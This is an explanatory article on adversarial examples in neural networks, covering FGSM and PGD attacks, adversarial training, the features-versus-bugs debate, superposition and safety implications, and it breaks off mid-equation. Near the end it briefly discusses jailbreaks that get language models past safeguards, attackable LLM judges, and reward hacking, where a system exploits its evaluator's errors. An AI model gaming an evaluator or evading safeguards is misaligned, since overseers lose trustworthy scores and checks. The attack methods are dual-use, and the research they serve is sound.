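# Adversarial examples: small input changes that fool neural networks, and what they imply for AI safety

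## What adversarial examples are and how they are found

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or constructed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an image-recognition network labels a photograph correctly but mislabels a copy with changes too faint for a person to notice, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied adversarial examples in spam filters since 2004 and in deep neural networks since 2013, and have since produced them for malware detectors, speech recognisers, game-playing programs and language models. They matter for AI safety because people use trained models where somebody has a reason to make them fail, and because developers use trained models to train and check other AI systems.

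### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

A classifier is a function f that maps an input x to one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A 224 × 224 colour image has three channels, so x contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network computes f in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network's output for x is far from the correct label y.

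To lower the loss, the training program computes a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The same calculation works for the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to x, written ∇ₓL, holds one number per pixel value, which gives how fast the loss would change if that value rose slightly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the image so that the loss rises.

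In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is a correctly classified input x plus a small change δ that makes f(x + δ) wrong. The size of δ is usually measured by its L∞ or L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank changes differently. Shifting every value in the 224-pixel picture by 0.007 gives an L∞ norm of 0.007 and an L2 norm of about 2.7, while switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm.

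A budget is one part of a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, what they may change and what they want. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lays out the usual options. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, and it is hard to interpret without knowing both.

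### From spam filters to deep networks

Spammers were fooling classifiers before academics studied the problem. By 2004 they had learned to get past filters by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled this contest mathematically. Its filter, a naive Bayes classifier, scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail and adds up the scores. The simulated spammer knew the scores, incurred a penalty for every change, and looked for the changes with the smallest total penalty that would bring a message under the filter's threshold. Of 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list, the filter missed 94 in their original form. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A second filter, designed to anticipate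 this strategy, missed 93. But when the two sides kept taking turns, the contest never settled, because words that helped hide spam in one round became suspicious in the next and useful again in the round after.

Naive Bayes is easy to fool because its score is a weighted sum, so a spammer can use the largest weights to choose what to add. For some years researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to fool. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes a malware detector from 2013 whose designers could get only 0.025% of malicious files past a non-linear classifier with their most aggressive attack. Biggio and Roli point out that this attack was suited to linear classifiers. For a non-linear function, the most useful changes differ from one input to another, and an attacker can use the gradient to find them for each input.

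Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) built an attack on that observation in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counts keywords in a file's structure. Removing keywords tends to break a file, so the attacker could only add them. Starting from a malicious file, the algorithm repeatedly took small steps that lowered the detector's suspicion score. If a step went beyond a set distance from the original, the algorithm moved the result back to that limit. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. The attacker could plan the attack nearly as well without access to the detector, using a substitute model trained on only 100 sample files. Neural networks seemed more robust at first, but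 only because their score was almost flat over wide regions, which left the algorithm without a useful gradient to follow. Evasion became much more successful when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached the same phenomenon from another direction and gave it its name. They were not thinking about malware. As Biggio and Roli tell it, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and expected that the smallest change able to flip a label would visibly alter the object or its background. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they posed this problem:

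minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here r is the change to the image and ‖r‖₂ is its L2 norm. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so they approximated it by using a standard gradient-based optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the label l. They searched for a weighting at which the label changed.

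"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reported an adversarial example very close to the original for every network and sample tested. On AlexNet, the image classifier whose 2012 results had drawn much of computer vision to deep learning, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. This is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. AlexNet labelled altered images of a school bus, a temple and other objects "ostrich", though the objects were still plainly recognisable.

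Their results on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, show that the size of a change matters little. Distortions of around 0.06 reduced the attacked models' accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for a person to read, but accuracy was still 51%.

Some adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the one they were made for, a property now known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves with no image in common, trained networks on each half, and tested them on adversarial examples made for networks trained on the other half. At minimal distortion, these examples caused error rates of 5% to 8%, compared with 2% to 3% for random noise of the same size. When the researchers scaled the distortion up to 0.1, the error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while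 noise of that size still caused under 3%. The effect was therefore not just an accident of one network's training run or one sample of data.

### Why tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered among ordinary inputs, as the rational numbers are among the reals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected that explanation and offered a simpler one that needs only a linear model with many input dimensions.

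Take a model whose output is a weighted sum of n inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker may change each input by at most ε. The best plan is to raise every input whose weight is positive by ε and lower every input whose weight is negative by ε, because then each change pushes the output the same way. Input i contributes ε|wᵢ|. If the weights have an average size of m, the total shift is

ε × m × n

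The shift in the output grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

The effect is large with numbers typical of an image. Suppose ε is 0.007, n is 150,528 as in the picture above, and every weight has size 0.01. The aligned change shifts the output by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.027. Both changes are equally large at every pixel and would look equally faint, but the aligned one moves the output 388 times as far, which is why noise is a poor way to look for adversarial examples.

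Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough. Designers favour components that behave in nearly linear ways because such networks are easier to train. If so, an attacker can treat the loss as a straight slope around the image and take the best step for that slope. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This takes only one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had needed a long optimisation.

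The paper's illustration, now the best-known example in the field, shows a photograph of a panda, a pattern of coloured static, and the sum of the two, which looks like the same panda. GoogLeNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled the sum a gibbon. The ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. FGSM also worked on large sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, an ε of 0.1 gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%, and the network assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The preprocessed pixel values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so a change of this size was not necessarily invisible. On MNIST, at an ε of 0.25, a simple linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits.

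The linear account can also explain transfer. An attack depends on the direction of the change, and many points along that direction will work. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that harms one tends to harm another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a linear classifier the examples they had made against a deep network. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A third model, built from units that respond only near particular points, chose the deep network's wrong label in 54.3% of the cases where both erred. The researchers conceded that linearity did not explain every shared mistake, and others have since proposed rival explanations based on the training data or the way networks store what they learn.

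### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

FGSM takes one large step based on the slope at the starting point, but the slope often changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the slope at each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack. Under an L∞ budget, it works as follows:

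1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If any value now lies more than ε from its original, set it back to the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks that took seven steps of size 2 with an ε of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel brightness. Seven such steps could change a pixel by 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with an ε of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

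PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change within the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks there. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart, but their heights were closely bunched, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that an isolated higher peak might exist. PGD also finds worse changes than FGSM does. One CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so testing it with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten percentage points.

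The same attack supplies a defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Szegedy and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues had both tried versions of the idea, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a single problem with one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ: E( max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

E stands for the average over labelled examples (x, y). The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. If the inner maximum were zero, or close to it, for every image, no change within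 the budget could fool the model. The formula doesn't cover changes outside the budget, and PGD only approximates the maximum. How well the method works in practice has to be tested, and the 45.8% above was a strong result in 2017.

### How the term widened

The discussion so far has assumed a tiny change to an input that the network handles correctly. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues noted that the literature had no consistent definition of an adversarial example. They preferred a broad definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, because real attackers seldom need their changes to be invisible. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but the audience will tolerate a cropped picture or a thick border. Gilmer and colleagues ranked attackers by how constrained they are. The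 most constrained must make a change that no person can detect, others must only preserve the content or avoid suspicion, and the least constrained may submit any input.

Biggio and Roli similarly criticized the focus on minimal changes. The smallest change that flips a label measures how sensitive a model is, but an attacker who wants to succeed will use the largest change allowed to make the model as confidently wrong as possible.

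Adversarial examples outside the laboratory can be plainly visible to people. Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, collect cases that include printed stickers, a sweatshirt that hides its wearer from a person detector, and a shadow that made a classifier misclassify a speed limit sign of 25 as 35. They object to the word "attack" because, in their view, the underlying fault is that the network has not properly learned its task.

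The input to a game-playing program is the position on the board, which an opponent influences through legal moves. A strategy that leads a strong program into a blunder ordinary players would avoid is an adversarial example in the broad sense. The requirement that the change be small doesn't apply here, because there is no original position to measure it from.

With language models, the term has widened to include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards to produce harmful content. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast these with the older image problem, in which each pixel could change by perhaps 8/255 at most and researchers simply counted wrong labels. Images needed a limit because swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog changes the correct answer, so it proves nothing about the classifier. Jailbreaks need no such limit because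 a model should never give harmful instructions, whatever the prompt. Any prompt that elicits them counts, whether it is a role-play, a long conversation or a string of gibberish. Jailbreaks are also harder to search for, because text comes in discrete pieces and an attacker cannot shift a word by 0.007 in the direction of a gradient. Success is now a matter of judgement too. Researchers commonly ask a second language model to decide whether a reply is harmful, and Rando and colleagues note that this judge may itself be open to attack.

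## Why they exist: flaws in the model or real patterns in the data

Most research into why adversarial examples exist has studied the original case, a faint change to an image that a classifier had labelled correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used their linear argument to explain how thousands of tiny changes add up, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that people cannot see. Since 2019 researchers have debated two answers. One is that these patterns are flaws in the model, unrelated to the objects being classified, in which case better training might remove them. The other is that they are real patterns in the data, which help with classification even though people don't use them.

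The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the patterns are real, networks trained separately on the same task should learn the same ones, so adversarial examples should transfer between them. A new network should also be able to learn something true about cats from changes that push images towards "cat". Neither should happen if an adversarial example exploits a flaw peculiar to one network. Under both explanations, people should be hard to fool with these changes, but a change aimed at "cat" could plausibly make a picture look slightly more like a cat to them only if the patterns are real.

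### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

The case for real patterns comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

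E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

which means that f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still points the right way after the attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even at γ = 0. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it predict the wrong label.

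By the linear argument, a weighted sum of thousands of pixel values can easily be such a feature. Ordinary training rewards only correlation with the label, so it doesn't penalise these features or favour ones like an ear or a tail.

To show that real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and use PGD to find a change, with an L2 norm of at most 0.5, that makes the classifier answer with that class.
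3. Label the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on normal images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. When the researchers chose targets at random, the new classifier still scored 63.3% on the normal test set. When they gave each class a fixed target, the next class on the list, it scored 43.7%. Ordinary training gives 95.3%, and guessing among ten classes gives 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the scores were 87.9% with random targets, 64.4% with fixed targets and 96.6% with ordinary training.

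The result with fixed targets is harder to explain away. In that training set, every image labelled "cat" is a picture of a bird plus a faint change that pushes the first classifier towards "cat". A new classifier that learned only from what a person can see in these pictures would call birds cats, and would get almost every normal test image wrong. The new classifier scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the faint changes that also holds for ordinary photographs of cats.

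This would also explain transfer. Networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data tend to find the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features in one network should reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five network designs on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from those images.

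In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They started with an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, altered an unrelated image until the network's last internal layer produced similar activations for both. They gave the altered image the training image's label. They then trained a new classifier normally on these "robust" images, and repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as a control. The table gives accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, with attack sizes limited by L2 distance.

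| Training images and method | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| "Robust" images, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| "Non-robust" images, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data produced a classifier with some resistance to attack, so the training method can't be the only cause of the weakness. But the classifier was still far less robust than the adversarially trained network, and researchers have since disagreed about why.

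### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build adversarial examples with no useful features in them. He trained ten extra networks on the same task as the target network. He then searched for changes that made the target network give a chosen wrong answer while the other ten kept giving the right one:

minimise L(f, x, wrong label) + average over the ten of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

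Here f is the network under attack and each fᵢ is one of the other networks. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, these examples fooled f 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). They fooled a newly trained network that was not used in the search only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with these examples, the new classifier scored 2.5% on the normal test set, against 23.7% when he used PGD examples. It had instead learned to associate the visible content of each image with the shifted label, such as "cat" for a bird, and gave that label 75.9% of the time.

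Nakkiran's other demonstration uses no non-robust features. The task is to tell all-black images (every pixel −1) from all-white ones (every pixel +1), with a little random noise added to each pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell the two apart under any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier. His explanation is that the network first learns the correct boundary, then has to bend it sharply around the mislabelled images, and the bends leave weak spots everywhere.

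Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the relabelling experiment. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by only 0.1, which is too little to reverse it. If the labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them, and a shift of 0.1 towards each assigned label creates a weak correlation that a new classifier can learn. Using only ten features that were provably robust to small changes, Goh reached 23.5% accuracy from the random-target images, so robust features could account for a fair part of the 63.3%. With fixed targets, the same method scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The objection therefore doesn't explain the 43.7% result, and Goh agreed that non-robust features plausibly explain most of it.

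In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone produces them. They had meant that removing the bugs would not be enough. They took Nakkiran's result as support, since the examples that failed to transfer were the ones that taught a new network nothing. They added that networks trained on the fixed-target images learn the faint association better than the visible one. Nakkiran's PGD figures support this under his L2 budget, where the new classifier gave the true label 33.2% of the time and the shifted label 27.3%, but not under the L∞ budget, where the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

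By the end of this exchange, nobody argued that all adversarial examples have one source. Nakkiran had shown that both kinds exist, but he had to add a term to the search to find the kind that doesn't transfer to other models, so it remained unclear how often an ordinary attack finds each kind.

### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested directly whether adversarial examples come from flaws in the model or real patterns in the data. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting weights, then compared the four networks' combined output on the original and adversarial images. If the output barely changed, they counted the example as a bug peculiar to the attacked network. If it changed about as much as it would between ordinary images of the two classes,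 the attack had changed something that all the networks relied on.

The answer depended on the perturbation budget, ε. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, at the loosest of the three thresholds, bugs fell from 64.3% of successful attacks at ε = 1/255 to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. A very small change is often enough to produce a bug, but when the budget is large enough to alter the shared features, PGD alters those instead. Since 8/255 is a common budget in robustness tests on CIFAR-10, most adversarial examples in such tests are probably of the "features" kind.

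The bugs were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured adversarial images built not to transfer, the attacked network went back to the original label 85.7% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Bugs and weaknesses in the shared features also responded to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flatter solutions, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013 per pixel under this method but rose to 0.051 under adversarial training.

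This measure counts anything the networks share as a feature of the data, but five networks with the same design and training could also share a flaw.

The same researchers also tested a classifier trained in the ordinary way on the "robust" images. It kept 42.2% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training kept 61.6%. The 8/255 budget is a harsher test than the original one, because changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the largest budget in the table above. Bugs accounted for under 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255, even though nothing in the new training data guards against them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the classifier had again found non-robust features in images meant to contain none. In their view, a feature depends on both the image and how the network processes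 it, so cleaning the data can't determine which features the network will use.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features should count as features. They trained networks on images built to contain only robust or only non-robust features, using three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They fitted a simple linear classifier on top of each network. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79.1% of the accuracy that normal images gave under each method, while those trained on non-robust features kept as little as 30.7%. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues call non-robust features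 shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

These results narrow the features view without overturning it. The definition of a useful feature requires only that it predict the label, and the relabelling experiment shows that some faint patterns do. Training without labels does little to make a network pick out a faint pattern in an image that otherwise shows something else. The results do rule out the stronger idea that these patterns are as much a part of what makes a cat a cat as its ears are. They also limit the claim about transfer, because transfer seems to require similar training as well as similar data.

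### Crowded representations

Researchers who study the internal workings of networks have proposed a mechanism that could produce both shared and unshared weaknesses. Superposition is a network's storing of more features than it has dimensions. Suppose that a layer represents each feature i as a direction vᵢ and that aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. With more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

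aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

On normal images most features are absent, so the sum stays small, but an attacker can raise many of them slightly at once. If 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the reading for "cat", as much as an actual cat might add. Small changes add up here as they do in the linear argument, but inside the network.

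Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, noticed that vulnerability in very small networks rose with the number of features per dimension, but they hesitated to say how much this explained adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions. Increasing superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18 they could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition in a realistic network, and they had to measure it indirectly. They suspect superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, though their experiments show only that it is probably one cause.

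The most detailed test comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In a small artificial task, they calculated the best attack from the arrangement of the feature directions, and PGD found almost the same one (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When the network had enough dimensions to keep its features separate, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Whether attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on how similarly the networks had arranged their features. Only 5% transferred when the inputs varied independently and the arrangements differed, compared with 98% when correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement.

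This weakens an inference that the features view had relied on. In these networks, an attack transfers because the networks all learned the same pattern of interference from the data, even though the attack adds no real evidence for the wrong class. Transfer is therefore compatible with a flaw that the networks share. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain the relabelling result, if adversarial changes are mixtures of parts that the network also uses for real recognition.

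It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, interference between the ten classes predicted the side effects of an attack well when that layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) and poorly when it had ten (0.16). Strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer, because the network used fewer dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that it may matter most when a network has limited capacity.

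In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) connects this account with non-robust features. He gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 faint ones to reconstruct. Adversarial training made them drop exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of sparsity he tried, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100. With fewer features to store, the networks had less superposition. The set-up largely guarantees this result, because the attack budget was 10% of the average input's size, or about 1 or more, while a faint feature never exceeded 0.2. Whether robust image classifiers drop features in the same way remains to be tested.

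A rival explanation is that networks are easy to fool because they use so little of the image. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* that the smallest change needed to fool a network can be only 1/√d of the change needed to fool the best possible classifier for the same task, where d is the number of input values. For the 224-pixel colour image described earlier, that is 1/388.

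A simple example shows how such a ratio can arise. Suppose every image in one class has the value +1 at each of its d pixels, and every image in the other has −1. To fool a classifier that averages all the pixels, an attacker must move the image by an L2 distance of √d. A classifier that reads a single pixel is just as accurate on clean images, but a distance of 1 is enough to fool it. Lu told the University of Iowa (2026) that fragility "isn't just because of some non-robust features in training data", and that the network uses only a small subset of the meaningful features. But the example fits both explanations, because the single pixel is a useful, non-robust feature of the data, and the network's mistake is to rely on it when the average was available. On this account, anyone who uses more of the image, as people may, should be harder to fool.

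### Whether people are fooled too

People do respond to some of these changes. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures in ways that fooled several networks at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The viewers had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog, and made more mistakes than when the researchers added the same pattern upside down. This suggests that the changes did more than degrade the picture. When the picture showed neither class, viewers tended to pick the class the change was aimed at.

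Adversarial changes can influence people even when they have plenty of time to look. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) let people compare two altered copies of a picture for as long as they liked, then asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. They chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of its 255 brightness steps. This slight bias in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than mistaking a panda for a gibbon, but there would be no reason to expect it if the changes only exploited a flaw in one network.

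Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* that small changes made with ordinary networks barely changed people's answers. Changes of the same size made with adversarially trained networks often altered what people reported seeing, and could steer them towards a category the researchers had chosen. The features view would roughly predict this, since adversarial training pushes a network away from patterns that only machines use. The result also means that human perception is less stable under small changes than the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes.

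## What they imply for AI safety: the main positions

Mislabelling a panda as a gibbon is harmless in itself, and neither explanation of adversarial examples establishes how much they matter for AI safety. Some researchers treat them as a security problem and ask what a real attacker would do. Others think they reveal something about learned models that would matter even if nobody attacked one. Critics of this broader view doubt that it extends from image classifiers to AI systems that make plans. A more practical group would rather assume that models will stay exploitable and design around that.

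### Attackers who don't need tiny changes

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and could not find a convincing one. Papers on defences often used the example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker who wants a crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind can also knock signs over.

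Gilmer and colleagues also warned that a defence against tiny changes can make a system easier to attack in other ways. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences raise the error rate on such inputs, which helps this attacker. They then tried larger changes on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, typically after about six tries.

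Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned the security view into a cost calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a robust model gives up z of that accuracy, and a fraction p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, the robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs, and every error costs the same. The two models break even when

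z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. This threshold doesn't account for training, which can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the robust model. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should keep the more accurate model and manage the risk through the design of the surrounding system.

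The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, which Raff and colleagues call unrealistic. A lender can often recover money from a customer approved by mistake, but not from a fraudster who has moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even accuracy falls to about 86.3% under the same cost equation, and a robust model becomes much easier to justify.

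Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper with Gilmer, disagreed with part of it. In a section setting out his own view, he argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. FGSM can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet it reliably fools most undefended models. He would weigh accuracy against robustness by estimating how often attackers will appear. For one defended image classifier, the defence was worth having if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of inputs and used the assumed attack. He and his colleagues had originally meant tiny changes to be a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that a solution would generalise. By 2018 the best defences still did little against other kinds of attack, because they were trained directly against the test.

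A recent physical case supports the criticism of tiny changes but complicates the focus on attackers. Many vehicles and robots judge distance with two side-by-side cameras. The system matches each point in one image with the same point in the other, then calculates distance from the shift between their positions. A repeating pattern offers several plausible matches. Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of the car to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking.

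The pattern was plainly visible, and the weakness affected conventional algorithms as well as AI models. Ordinary objects such as a striped fence can cause the same error, so Rampazzi calls it a safety problem and not just one of sophisticated attackers. Her team's defences change how the system handles repeated patterns instead of adding more examples of them to the training data.

### What the errors reveal about learned models

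In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that works on naturally occurring data but turns out to be fake elsewhere. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, describes developers who think they have taught a machine to recognise birds when it has learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes obvious non-birds and leaves out obvious birds. This mismatch already exists before an attacker exposes it.

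Adversarial examples entered AI safety through work on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, noted that a reward function learned by a neural network could be vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) summarised a new agenda that listed robustness alongside monitoring and alignment, and divided robustness into coping with rare events and withstanding adversarial examples.

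The connection to reward hacking is that a search for high scores also finds the evaluator's mistakes. An evaluator here is a learned model whose judgement trains, selects or checks another system. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 plans and picks the one that its evaluator scores highest. Each score is the plan's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of them averages about 5.4. Because value and error contribute equally to the spread,

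E[ true value | score ] = score / 2

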